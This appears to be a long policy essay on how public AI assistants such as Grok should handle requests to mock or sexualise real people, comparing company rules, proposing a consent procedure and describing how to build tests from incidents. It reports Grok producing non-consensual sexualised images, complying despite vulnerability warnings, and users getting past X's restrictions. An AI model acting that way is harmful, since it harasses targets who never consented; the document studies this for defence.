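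It is less certain that this reason would outweigh the student's request. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likewise found that users can still explicitly override user-level rules, and he regards the new version as similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The comparison by 日本時事新聞 doesn't mention any change to the rule against abuse, so a requester can probably still waive that rule on someone else's behalf.

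Under the new default on social norms, the model should follow the norms of its setting, which could help or hurt a target. In an office, those norms would usually rule out a public joke about a colleague's weight. But in a thread where forty people are already insulting a stranger, the local norm is to insult her. Alice Marwick's interviews suggested that many harassers think they are enforcing their community's norms, so a model that took its norms from the thread could join in the harassment. The default would protect targets better if it referred to the norms of the wider public, or of the people the reply is about.

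OpenAI also changed its rule on *side effects*, the unintended consequences of what the model does. If a side effect would harm other people more than social norms allow, the model needs explicit and specific permission, 日本時事新聞 reports. This is close to a consent rule, except that the permission seems to come from the user rather than the people who would be harmed. The rule also fits insults poorly, because hurting the target is often the requester's aim rather than a side effect. A root-level rule in the October 2025 version directed the model to prefer approaches that cause little disruption to users and non-users. In the new version, the whole rule on side effects is a user-level default. Mowshowitz regrets the demotion, although according to the AI model he consulted, it changed little in practice.

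The closest thing to a rule on public posting is in a new section on context in OpenAI's Model Spec. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes the principle of *contextual integrity*, under which something that suits a private reply may be out of place in an email, a Slack message or a document. In OpenAI's example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. A public assistant could apply the same principle to what users tell it about other people. If a man has privately asked for advice about his sister's divorce and later tags the assistant in public to ask for a joke about her, the assistant should not mention the divorce.

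This principle concerns which facts are appropriate to share with an audience. It is less useful for judging a nasty joke based only on the target's public posts, because the joke reveals no private information.

Another passage seems more promising. OpenAI says the model can raise concerns, such as that a user might regret sending an angry email, and then leave the decision to the user. In a private chat, someone who wants to humiliate a former friend could get a draft and a warning, then take time to decide whether to send it. An assistant that posts both publicly takes that decision away from the user.

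### Examples with overdetermined answers

More broadly, Mowshowitz thinks many of the examples added in the new version have *overdetermined* answers, meaning that several separate reasons support the same response. Such an example shows the model what to do in that case, but not which reason should take priority when they conflict.

The pregnancy example seems to have this fault. Revealing the news would breach the user's privacy, add nothing to a work message and probably make her furious, so it is plainly wrong even without a theory of contextual integrity. The right response would be harder to determine if she were handing over a project because of the pregnancy and her colleagues needed an explanation.

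The criticism doesn't apply to every new example. 日本時事新聞 describes one in which a user who once asked the model not to let him order sweets on impulse now wants to order a lava cake. OpenAI treats both placing the order straight away and flatly refusing as violations. The model should ask whether he means to make an exception. His earlier and present wishes really do conflict, and the example shows how to deal with that.

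OpenAI's standard for choosing examples supports Mowshowitz. In March, OpenAI wrote that it uses a small number of examples, picks the most informative, and often chooses a hard prompt near an important decision boundary. The older example of the balding professor doesn't meet that standard as a guide to public mockery. He asks for a joke about himself, he mentions no protected trait, and nothing suggests that anyone else will read the answer. For a public assistant, the important boundary is between requests for jokes about oneself and requests for jokes about someone else.

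Mowshowitz also objects to OpenAI removing "kindness" and a user-level section called "Love humanity", a change the company described as retiring style guidance. He doesn't think loving humanity is a matter of style. Kindness is especially important for requests to mock someone, because no specific rule covers most of them and the assistant has to rely on a general reluctance to hurt people. The removal may matter less than it seems, since users could already override a user-level section by explicitly asking for something unkind, and care now covers part of what the removed text did.

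### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz writes that it puts more emphasis on character and virtue than the Model Spec, which relies on principles and rules of action. Claude therefore has fewer rules to consult and relies more on its own judgement.

The constitution distinguishes *principals*, whose instructions Claude should follow, from other people, whose interests Claude should still consider. In a public thread, the requester would be a principal and the target usually wouldn't. Anthropic compares Claude to a building contractor who gives clients what they want but doesn't break the safety codes that protect everyone else. By this comparison, Claude should treat the student's wishes as instructions, but the professor's interests limit how Claude may carry them out.

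When Claude weighs a possible harm, it should consider how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it would affect, how directly Claude would cause it, and whether the only people at risk have consented. The question of consent comes closest to covering what OpenAI's rule leaves out. For example, only a professor himself can accept the risk of being roasted, so his student's request to roast him doesn't count as consent.

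Weighing harms in this way makes Claude's behaviour less predictable. Anthropic also wants Claude to value creative work and avoid needless refusals, so one model might write a mild version of the student's joke and the next might decline. In a related argument for explicit rules, OpenAI says that people would have no way to debate exactly what a model should refuse if its only rule were to be helpful and safe. That objection applies only partly to Anthropic's constitution, which gives Claude far more guidance. But an operator still can't learn from the constitution how Claude will handle a thousand requests for roasts.

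Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a short list of limits that no instruction can change, including a ban on generating child sexual abuse material. The list doesn't cover humiliating or sexualising adults, so those requests depend on Claude's judgement and Anthropic's other policies. The usage policy forbids customers to use Claude to humiliate, bully or harass individuals, or to generate sexually explicit content.

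Some of the constitution's protections for dignity apply only to users. For example, an operator can't make Claude demean users in ways those users don't want, and users can ask for harsh feedback on their own work. Both provisions suit a private chat, where the person who might be hurt is the one typing. In a public thread, a target who never tagged the assistant would be protected only by the general duty to consider other people's interests.

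### xAI's policy and prompts

xAI's acceptable-use policy bans pornographic likenesses even of people who agree, so in that respect it is stricter than a rule based on consent. In another respect it is much looser, because a swimsuit or a leotard isn't usually pornographic. Many of the images that Grok posted in January 2026 may therefore not have breached this clause. X's later block on editing real people into revealing clothing went further.

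The policy also addresses users, although Grok makes the images. Users who broke it could lose their accounts, but the ban would protect targets in advance only if xAI also built it into Grok's training, prompts or filters. The cases the Delft researchers found after X's January restrictions suggest xAI had not done this well enough.

OpenAI's rule allows the model to produce abuse only if a user explicitly asks for it. The instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's offensive replies in July 2025 told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so a hostile tone could be enough. If OpenAI's coworker example took place in a thread full of jokes about slow typists, OpenAI's rule would still require sympathy, while xAI's instruction would have favoured another joke.

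xAI deserves some credit for publishing its prompts. Outsiders could compare the offensive replies with the instructions behind them, which is impossible when an operator keeps its prompts secret. But a prompt can change within days, as the line about "politically incorrect" claims did, so anyone who judges an incident needs the version that was in force at the time. A published prompt also can't reveal what a model learned in training or which requests a filter would have blocked.

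### The documents compared

Unlike the others, Meta's policy on bullying and harassment governs what people post on its platforms. It is still useful for comparison because Meta wrote it for posts that other people can see, and because whether some insults stay up depends on whether the target reports them.

The table compares the documents on requests about adults. For OpenAI, it uses the October 2025 text and notes the reported changes of October 2026.

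| Document | Ridicule of a private person | Ridicule of a public figure | Sexualised depiction | Public posting | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Avoid gratuitous abuse unless explicitly asked; no hateful content | Same rules | Erotica restricted; "hard line" on sexual deepfakes in a comment | General rule on side effects; since October 2026, also whether information suits the audience | The abuse rule doesn't require the target's |
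| Anthropic's constitution and usage policy | Weigh the harm; no humiliation or harassment | Same approach | Weigh the harm; no sexually explicit content | Number of people affected is one factor | One factor in weighing harm |
| xAI's policy and July 2025 prompt | Match the tone of the post | Same instruction | No pornographic likenesses | The @grok account has its own prompt | Makes no difference to the ban on pornographic likenesses |
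| Meta's policy for users' posts | Severe abuse banned; some insults removed if the target reports them | Severe abuse banned; more criticism allowed | Derogatory sexualised images banned | Covers posts directly | The target's report decides some cases |

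## A rule for public requests, tested on cases

An operator can have its assistant check a person's consent, their public role and the subject of the joke before it posts anything about them. The procedure below is a proposal that rests more on argument than on experiments, and nobody has tried it on a live platform.

| Step | Question | If the answer is yes, the assistant | Status | Who may lift it |
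|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would the result sexualise a real person? | Declines | Fixed limit | Nobody in the thread, including the person shown |
| 2 | Are there signs that the target is under 18? | Keeps to kind jokes and fair comment on public work | Fixed limit | Nobody |
| 3 | Is the target an identifiable private person? | Keeps to mild jokes about things they chose to say or do | Default | The target |
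| 4 | Is the joke about a body, grief or a protected trait? | Looks for a joke about conduct instead | Default | The target, for themselves only |
| 5 | Does the draft contain a false claim that readers could believe? | Takes the claim out | Fixed limit | Nobody |
| 6 | Would the reply land in a private target's thread or notifications? | Leaves out their username, and replies under their post only to answer what they wrote | Default | The target |
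| 7 | Has the target's own account agreed? | Relaxes steps 3, 4 and 6 as far as the target agreed | Default: no evidence means no consent | The target, who can withdraw at any time |

Consent comes last because it can only relax defaults, so opening a request with "she's fine with it" doesn't change the result of step 1. The check for false claims comes late because the assistant needs a draft to check.

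Step 1 is stricter than the principle behind it, which would allow a sexualised picture of an adult who consents. It is stricter because the assistant can't tell from a thread whether the person asking is the person in the photo, or how old that person is. Public examples also encourage imitation, even when the subject consents. Musk agreed to his own bikini picture, but Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) describes him as promoting the trend. An operator that verified identity and age could offer adults such edits of themselves in a private tool.

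At step 2, the assistant should look for real signs that the person may be a minor, such as a stated age, a school uniform or a young face. If the mere possibility were enough, the assistant could hardly joke about anyone.

The target can lift step 4 only for themselves. A wheelchair user may ask for jokes about his own chair, but he can't agree on behalf of other disabled people to a joke that treats them all as a burden.

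Step 6 matters for most requests. Bobek and colleagues found that 79.8% of requests to Grok were replies in existing threads, and that users typically called on Grok about five hours after a thread began. By then many people may have joined in, so the assistant also needs the operator's count of its recent replies about the person being targeted.

The operator may tighten any step and choose the assistant's tone, but may not waive a default on a target's behalf. This limit is the main difference from OpenAI's rule on abuse.

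### Four ways to answer

Suppose a senator voted in March to cut the national weather service, and a user asks for a joke about the vote. The assistant can comply: "The senator voted against the weather service in March and was surprised by rain in April."

If the user asks the assistant to "destroy this fat clown" over the vote, it can post the same joke, which targets the senator's conduct. It doesn't need to announce that it left out the senator's weight.

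When another user asks for a joke about a stranger's wedding dress, the assistant can offer a different joke, such as "I'll leave the bride alone, but I have a lot to say about wedding buffets." If no part of a request is worth answering, it can decline in one sentence, like "I'll pass on this one."

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people in the United States were given questions to put to a chatbot, imagined a harmless or malicious purpose for each, and rated the replies. They liked full compliance best, even when the imagined purpose was malicious, and flat refusals least. *Partial compliance*, a vague answer that never openly refuses, lowered positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals that gave a reason or offered related information fell between these two.

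This is a good reason to give requesters something when possible. But everyone in the study judged the replies from the requester's point of view, in a private exchange with one question and one answer. The researchers didn't measure what a target or an audience would think.

Partial compliance also works differently for insults than for questions about explosives, where a vague answer leaves out the dangerous part. If the assistant wrote that the bride's dress was "certainly a choice", the requester would probably be happier than with a refusal, but the assistant would still have mocked her in public. It does better to joke about something else than to tone down the insult.

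### Refusing in front of an audience

AI models tend to give moral reasons when they refuse. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified the refusals. About 70% gave an ethical reason and 23% gave no reason. In 39% of refusals, the model immediately offered a safer alternative. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, while those from early 2026 apologised in 4% at most. The researchers worry that moralising may shame or provoke users, though they didn't test how users react.

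A short refusal gives the requester less to argue with than a lecture does. This matters more in a public thread than in a private chat, because the assistant would be scolding him in front of an audience, which gives him a reason to argue back and keep the conversation going under the target's post.

The refusal shouldn't repeat the insult either. An assistant that replies "I won't joke about her miscarriage" tells every reader that she had one. The assistant also shouldn't invite the audience to condemn the requester, who may be fourteen or may have misjudged a joke between friends. In Marwick's account, networked harassment begins with a public accusation, and an assistant makes one when it writes "look what this user just asked me for".

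In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how bystanders judge a chatbot that publicly answers hateful posts. The participants opposed hate speech but seldom spoke up online. They rated replies that offered facts or reasons modestly higher than replies that denounced the speaker or expressed support for the target. Some feared that a hostile reply from a bot would make aggression seem normal. One said a rebuttal "really felt like attacking someone". Others found it empty when a bot expressed solidarity.

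The study tested rebuttals rather than refusals, so it applies to refusals only indirectly. It does suggest that if the assistant has to say more than "I'll pass", it should state the correct fact. When someone asks for a joke blaming Liverpool fans for Hillsborough and others in the thread believe the accusation, the assistant can write, "The 2016 inquests found that the fans weren't to blame."

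The assistant should often say nothing, since unanswered requests are already common on X. Silence is best when a request plainly abuses someone in the thread, or when many people are asking for the same thing. If fifty users ask the assistant to insult a woman and it politely declines each time, she gets fifty more notifications.

If the assistant stays silent, a requester who doesn't know whether a rule or a technical fault blocked his request may keep trying. The operator can explain the reason to him privately. The assistant should answer publicly when it can serve a reasonable aim behind the request, correct a damaging falsehood, or confirm to a target that it will stop.

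### Eight cases

A man asks the assistant to roast his last ten posts. The request comes from the account that wrote them, so he has waived steps 3, 4 and 6 for himself, and the assistant can be as rude about the posts as he likes. If a stranger then asks for a harsher roast, the man's consent doesn't cover it, but the assistant can ask him whether he wants one.

Friends who tease each other are harder to recognise. Suppose Ana tags the assistant and asks it to make fun of Ben for always being late. If Ben has just mocked Ana's cooking in the same thread, he has joined in the teasing, so the assistant can write, "Ben has never missed the end of a film." If Ben hasn't posted in the thread, the assistant has only Ana's word that they are friends. It can still joke about his lateness without tagging him, but it shouldn't joke about his divorce unless Ben asks for it himself.

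For the joke about the senator's vote, the assistant mostly has to get the facts right. The joke is about an official's job, so it doesn't matter that it appears under her own post. But if the cut to the weather service was one line in a thousand-page budget, "voted against the weather service" is misleading, and the assistant should mention the budget.

Suppose a guest films a waiter dropping a wedding cake, and by evening millions of people have watched the clip. A user asks the assistant to identify the waiter and roast him. The assistant shouldn't try to identify him. Step 3 also leaves little to joke about, because he didn't choose to drop the cake. The assistant can joke about the situation instead: "Somewhere a baker is watching this with the sound off." Once it has posted several jokes about the clip, it should stop answering such requests, because even mild jokes prolong the attention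 on him.

An assistant should treat a critic of its operator's owner like anybody else, and give the owner no more than it would give a stranger who made the same request. In September 2026 Musk asked Grok for a "vulgar" roast of the singer Billie Eilish over an advert for her perfume, according to Comic Sands' *Elon Musk Dragged After Turning To Grok To Write 'Vulgar' Roast* (2026). Eilish is a public figure and the advert is public conduct, so the assistant could mock the advert, with swearing if the requester wants it, while leaving out her body.

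Fairness also requires the assistant to write equally harsh jokes about the owner. Grok has sometimes criticised Musk, and *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reports one such reply from November, but a single reply can't show how Grok treats his critics. A former employee with three hundred followers is more at risk than a famous singer. She is a private person, and the owner's fans could easily start a pile-on, so steps 3 and 6 apply to her in full.

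In another thread, a user posts a photo of a colleague in a work suit and asks the assistant to change it to an evening dress. Later requests change the colour, the fabric and the weather, and the next edit would put her in a wet, clinging dress. Step 1 applies to the whole change from the original photo, including edits that other users requested, so the assistant should decline. The operator should remove the earlier versions and keep a record of who asked. In the Delft data, Fontana and colleagues found that 170 repeat requesters, about a fifth of the users involved, accounted for 56.2% of the confirmed cases.

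Suppose a man gets the assistant to insult a woman's looks, and she then tags the assistant and writes, "Now do him." The operator should first delete the original insult, which the assistant should never have posted. The man hasn't agreed to jokes about his own looks by requesting one about hers, but he did choose to make the request, so the assistant can joke about that once: "He outsourced the insult and still had to wait for delivery." The assistant can do this without turning the crowd on him, because it is answering the woman he attacked and doesn't call on anyone else to respond. If others ask for more, it should decline.

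The last case is a real exchange, reproduced by Migliarini and colleagues. A user asked Grok to translate a message of condolence about deadly rains in Nepal, adding swearwords and using the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg, and Grok did. The assistant should apply the steps to what it is about to post, whatever voice the user has chosen for it. A comic version of a condolence message is a joke about grief, and the bereaved haven't agreed to it. A plain translation harms nobody, so the assistant can post that instead.

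### Objections

Most of these steps restrict requesters for the good of others, not for their own good, so they aren't paternalistic. Some people will still call the procedure paternalistic because a company would be deciding which jokes adults may ask for. The charge is stronger when an adult wants a revealing edit of her own photo. The assistant refuses because it can't tell her apart from someone else using her photo, but she still doesn't get the edit she wanted.

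The assistant might also become bland. Migliarini and colleagues found that Grok's posts drew 37.5% fewer replies and 8.3% fewer likes than users' posts in the same conversation. They suspect that its neutral tone and lack of a social identity explain this. An operator could reasonably fear that a careful assistant would be even duller.

But the steps mostly limit what a joke is about, so the assistant can still be sharp about a vote or an advert. Getting fewer replies can also be a benefit. In a comparison of 100 corrections of misinformation, Caramancion found that 72% of those written by people drew a personal attack within a day, and none of those made through Grok did. The study was observational, and users who call on Grok may differ from those who argue for themselves. Still, people may leave an assistant's posts alone partly because there is nobody to fight with.

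Powerful people could try to use the procedure to avoid ridicule. A minister might call a scandal a private grief, or tell the assistant to stop. A target's objection should therefore end jokes about private matters but not about official conduct, and the assistant should judge for itself whether a subject is private.

Users will also complain about inconsistency. The assistant may joke about one man's baldness because he asked for it and refuse to joke about another's, and people who see only the second thread will suspect bias. Different answers are a fault only when the operator can't point to the step that explains the difference. This seemed to happen in March 2026, when some requests for "vulgar" posts went unanswered and others were fully met. No procedure will remove all such variation. The Delft annotators, for example, sometimes disagreed about whether an image was intimate or whether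 it showed a real person.

The hardest objection comes from operators who sell an irreverent persona. X advertises Grok's rebellious streak, and permissiveness brings in users. In *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, Bell (2026) reports that sexual and other "not safe for work" uses make up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. During the surge of sexualised images in January, X's head of product said that engagement was the highest in the company's history, though Conger and colleagues note that he didn't mention the images.

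An assistant can be irreverent without choosing victims who never volunteered, just as insult comedians can leave alone audience members who look unhappy about it. But a persona can weaken other instructions. xAI blamed Grok's offensive replies in July 2025 on lines in its instructions, including one describing it as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". In the statement that Willison reproduced, the company said that such lines had led Grok to ignore its core values in some circumstances to make replies engaging. The fixed limits therefore need a separate check on the output that personality instructions in the system prompt can't affect. None of this gives operators a commercial reason to adopt the procedure, so if permissiveness is profitable, the pressure to adopt it will have to come from regulators, courts or advertisers.

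### Fixed rules and judgement

An operator could write every step as a fixed rule, or tell the assistant to be decent and let it judge each case. OpenAI argues that explicit rules help when a model has only the current conversation and rarely has full information about the user's situation. Such rules also make its answers to similar requests more consistent. Both points apply strongly in a public thread, where the assistant has little information about the people involved and everyone can compare its answers.

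Fixed rules fail when their wording doesn't match the harm. Grok, for example, still posted leotard pictures after X's January rule. They can also block good jokes. "Never mention a disability" would stop a user from pointing out that a politician with a stammer once mocked an opponent for stammering, and "never joke about grief" would stop a widow from getting a dark joke about her own husband's funeral.

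Judgement handles those exceptions better, but it bends under pressure. Migliarini and colleagues traced most of the toxic replies they examined to users who gave Grok a character to play or wrote in a hostile tone that it copied. A thread full of insults applies that pressure repeatedly. Requesters can also keep trying. Suppose that an assistant wrongly grants 2% of abusive requests, and that fifty users each ask it to sexualise the same woman. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one request succeeds is:

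1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

With a fixed limit, the assistant can still miss some of these requests, but users can't argue it into an exception. A fixed limit also makes it easier to add a second check that applies the same rule. If that check also misses 2% of cases, independently of the first, only 0.04% of requests get past both, and the chance that at least one of the fifty succeeds falls to about 2%. In practice, the two checks would tend to miss some of the same cases, so the improvement would be smaller.

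The two approaches therefore suit different steps. A single failure involving a sexualised image, a minor or a believable false accusation can do serious harm, and worthwhile exceptions are rare, so those limits should be fixed. A rule against jokes about conduct would need many exceptions, and a mistake there usually does less damage, so the assistant needs room to judge those jokes.

OpenAI compares its specification to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs case law to interpret it. An operator could build up similar case law by publishing short rulings on hard requests, with names removed and the deciding step given. A ruling that a leotard edit counts as revealing clothing would have closed the gap in X's January rule. Users who were refused a joke could also look up a similar case to see whether the assistant had treated them differently.

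## Building evaluations from real incidents

An operator that adopts a rule for public requests needs to test whether its assistant follows it. Real incidents make better tests than invented prompts because they contain the photos, in-jokes and unfinished quarrels that an engineer would leave out. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI published its first test prompts for its specification and said it would add "cases uncovered through real-world use".

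### From an incident to a test item

Public incident databases help testers find cases, but their entries are usually too short to use as tests. The OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026), for example, sums up a long Reuters investigation in a few lines, without the prompts or pictures. Testers therefore have to go back to the original thread. The dispute over José Ramón López Beltrán could become a test item as follows:

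1. Save the whole thread, including his post, earlier replies, the request, the assistant's answer and all images. Record the date and the system prompt in force.
2. Replace him with the invented son of an invented president. Add a short fact sheet, since the assistant can't search the web for an invented man.
3. Write a harmful request, such as one for a joke about his weight.
4. Write a harmless twin that differs only in its subject, such as a request for a joke about defending national sovereignty from a mansion abroad.
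5. Keep an open-ended version that just asks the assistant to respond to his post, to see whether it adds insults that nobody requested.
6. Ask several people to label which answers would be acceptable.
7. Put all the versions together, either in the set that developers may see or in the set that the testers hold back.

Test cases need to include the surrounding thread, because most requests depend on something earlier in it. Bouchaud found that 95.3% of posts mentioning Grok were replies, and that in 97.5% of those the requester hadn't written the original post. A request such as "Now do her" is meaningless without the post above it. Missing images and context were also among the reasons the Delft annotators disagreed.

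The test should run on the finished product, including its system prompt and filters. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), Jiao, Chen and colleagues coded 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. Harm appeared most often alongside misuse, poor governance or an unsuitable setting, and less often alongside a defect in the model. In one case, pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nudes of girls in their school. The girls had never used the app, so safeguards based on the user's age or consent could not have protected them. The researchers warn that their data reflects what gets reported, and a test set built from news stories would have the same bias.

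### Replacing real people

A test that sexualises a stranger's photo would repeat the abuse, so testers need synthetic images or photos of people who have consented. Journalists have used photos of themselves. *VETO* (2026), a study of ways to protect images from AI editing, used synthetic images, partly to test defamatory edits on realistic pictures without defaming real people. Two researchers independently reviewed each pair of image and instruction, and kept it only if both agreed that the edit was clear and that they could judge the result.

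Filtering out ambiguous requests makes scores more reliable, but those requests cause many of the mistakes in real threads. Testers can keep these requests in a separate set and check whether the assistant treats similar cases alike, without counting any single answer as wrong.

Synthetic people can't stand in for celebrities, because a model may recognise celebrities and treat them differently. For jokes about public conduct, testers can use real politicians and their voting records. For sexualised edits of famous people, an operator can disconnect the image generator and record whether the request would have reached it. This tests the filter without producing an image, but outsiders can't do it without the operator's help.

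### The harmless twin

An assistant that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of harmful requests, so each one is paired with a harmless twin that the assistant should fulfil. For a request to make a colleague's work suit see-through, the twin might be a request to make the suit blue.

Paired requests work only if the wording doesn't give away which one is harmful, so the harmless request should be the ruder one in about half the pairs. For example, an assistant that judges requests by their rudeness would wrongly refuse "Write something savage about this clown's vote on the buses" and wrongly comply with "Could you kindly write a verse about his late daughter?"

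### Holding items back

Developers may train on published test items, deliberately or by accident, and then a good score shows only that the model has learned the test. Testers therefore keep some items secret. But choosing them at random isn't enough when many requests are nearly identical, because a secret item tests very little if a near-copy of it is public. In *Grok’d*, the Centre for Information Resilience reports that more than half of the Grok requests it collected contained similar or repeated language.

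Testers should group items by wording, thread and requester before splitting them. Otherwise, a few prolific users could dominate the test, as nine accounts did in the Delft data.

### Annotators and privacy

Someone has to look at the worst material, and Fontana and colleagues left all the flagged conversations to one reviewer to spare others. As a compromise, a second reviewer could check a random 300 of them, which would measure agreement on hard cases without doubling the exposure.

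To reduce exposure further, reviewers can read the request first and open the image only if they can't decide from the text alone. Software can also blur the image or remove its colour. Reviewers should be able to stop at any time without giving a reason.

The people in the threads need protection as well. The Delft team removed usernames before storing the data and ran its AI models on its own computers, so no images went to an outside company. It published only general types of request, because a list of working prompts would have helped abusers. Anyone who releases a text test set should also paraphrase the posts, because searching for an exact sentence online can lead to the target.

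A user's consent doesn't cover the other people they mention. OpenAI tests new models on conversations from ChatGPT users who allow it to use their data, after removing identifying details. But if a man complains to a chatbot about his sister, he may have agreed to this use, while she hasn't. Testers should delete a test item if the post it is based on disappears or the person the post targets objects.

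### The legal bar on images of minors

Testers must not ask an assistant to sexualise a child to find out whether it will, because if it complies, they have made an illegal image. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) warns that researchers who publish a model, as well as companies, can face legal risk over such images.

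In *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Riana Pfefferkorn told Tech Policy Press that testers in the United States work "with one hand tied behind their backs". Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing child sexual abuse material, but stricter federal law still applies. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow exemption for companies that test in good faith. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks for something similar in state law.

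British developers faced the same obstacle, DIGIT reports. The government responded by proposing an amendment to the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act in April 2026. The amendment would let ministers designate AI developers and charities as authorised testers, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. Only some of the Act's provisions came into force on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), so developers need to check that the power is in force and that ministers have designated them as testers.

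Everyone else can test the parts of the system separately. They can check whether it recognises children in ordinary, clothed photos. They can then temporarily set the filter to block a harmless edit to children's photos, such as adding a red hat, and see whether it stops the edit before the generator starts. Tests of mockery can use invented teenagers described in text. Common Sense Media used test accounts with stated ages from 13 to 17 to check what Grok offered young users on its app, its website and X.

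Testers may also come across illegal images in real threads. They should agree on a procedure with a lawyer before collecting anything, report any illegal images to the authorities, and never copy them into the test set.

### How reliable the labels are

To build a test set from public traffic, researchers first have to find the few abusive threads among thousands of ordinary ones. The share of flagged cases that are correct is the detector's *precision*. For the Delft team's AI model, it was the number of confirmed conversations divided by the number of flagged ones:

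precision = 1,526 / 2,643 ≈ 58%

The other 1,117 were false alarms, about 2.3% of the roughly 48,500 conversations that were not confirmed cases. Those conversations outnumbered the confirmed cases by 32 to one, so even this small error rate produced almost as many false alarms as real cases. If half the conversations had been abusive, a detector that caught 98% of real cases with the same false-alarm rate would have had a precision of about 98%. Testers therefore need to measure precision again whenever they use a detector on new data.

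They also have to check what the detector missed. If they read *n* unflagged conversations and find no abuse, up to about 3/*n* of all unflagged conversations could still contain abuse, at 95% confidence. The Delft team checked 100, and even finding no abuse in those could not rule out a share of two or three percent. Ruling out a share of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 conversations with no abuse found.

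Human labels also contain errors. On the Delft team's 200 test conversations, half of which the model had flagged, kappa among the three annotators was 0.725 for whether the user had requested NSII and 0.736 for whether Grok had complied. If they answered yes and no about equally often, pairs of annotators agreed on roughly 86% of the conversations for the first question and 87% for the second. They probably agreed less on the flagged half, which contained most of the borderline cases, and the single reviewer saw only flagged conversations.

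Jiao and colleagues found similar agreement on types of harm (0.73 on a related statistic). By the convention they cite, values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. If people disagree this often about the right answer, a two-point difference between two assistants may be due more to the labels than to how the assistants behave.

### Prevalence and compliance

The Delft figure of 3% is a *prevalence*, the share of observed interactions that contain the harmful outcome. It is not a *compliance rate*, the share of harmful requests that the assistant fulfils, so it doesn't mean that Grok refused 97% of such requests. The compliance rate can't be calculated from this study because the researchers kept only conversations in which Grok had generated an image, which left out nearly everything that Grok refused or ignored.

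An invented example shows how far apart the two figures can be:

| Invented figures | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for sexualised edits | 100 | 30 |
| Refused or ignored | 70 | 0 |
| Fulfilled | 30 | 30 |
| All images posted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Prevalence | 3% | 3% |
| Compliance rate | 30% | 100% |

Assistant B never refuses, but has the same prevalence because fewer people ask for abusive images. Prevalence can also rise when the assistant hasn't changed. Suppose A's operator starts charging for image editing. Casual users leave and the total number of images halves, but determined abusers pay and keep going. The 30 abusive images are now 6% of the total, up from 3%.

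To calculate a compliance rate, researchers need a random sample of all requests, including those that got no reply. They should decide which requests are harmful before looking at the results, then count how many of those the assistant fulfilled. The Delft team's two million conversations included almost 1.99 million without a Grok image, and some of these may have contained written refusals. Including those refusals would give a rate for answered requests but still leave out silent refusals, which could be numerous, since Grok leaves more than a third of the posts that call on it unanswered.

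Bouchaud collected posts mentioning Grok and images by Grok as separate samples, so nobody can match requests to results. The Reuters count from 2 January started from requests, so Reuters could report that Grok had at least partly fulfilled about 27% of them.

X has the complete records. Fontana and colleagues requested access in late 2025 under a Digital Services Act provision for research on systemic risks, but X declined. The researchers instead collected public replies through their own accounts, which they say probably broke X's rules. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the platform also blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch.

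### Controlled tests by journalists and auditors

Outsiders can make up for the missing records by writing the requests themselves, because then they know how many they sent. In January 2026, CBS News tested Grok on a consenting reporter's photo, using both the tool for verified X users and the free Grok app. It sent requests from a British device and through connections that appeared to come from Belgium and the United States, and Grok complied for each location.

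CBS News gave no count of attempts, so its test shows that the safeguards could fail but not how often. Grok's explanation is still useful for designing tests. According to that explanation, it treated such an edit as "creative fiction" unless the person was clearly a public figure. If that is accurate, people who weren't clearly public figures got the least protection, and a test that used only celebrities would have missed the problem.

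Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a larger test. Nine reporters, six men and three women, gave Grok ordinary pictures of themselves and each other, all fully dressed. They invented stories in which the pictures showed friends, colleagues or strangers who hadn't consented, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating images. They didn't ask for full nudity or sex acts. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the counts:

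| Dates in January 2026 | Prompts | Fulfilled | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

Chance alone could explain the lower rate in the second batch, because with so few prompts the margin of error on the 14-point difference is about 17 points. Reuters also couldn't tell whether xAI had changed anything.

In 31 of the 45 successful prompts in the first batch, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was especially vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. The compliance rate for each warning also depends on how many of the ten failed prompts carried it. Warnings about vulnerability did little to stop Grok, which complied with between 76% of those prompts (31 of 41, if all ten failed prompts carried the warning) and 100% (31 of 31, if none did).

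In one exchange, a reporter told Grok that a colleague was shy, then that the colleague had suffered abuse as a child, and later that he had seen the pictures and was crying. Grok kept making more pictures even after being told this, which a test of single prompts would not have shown.

Grok replied that a request was inappropriate only seven times. Other attempts got no reply, an error message or a picture of somebody else. Testers should record these outcomes separately, because an operator can't rely on an error to protect anyone next time.

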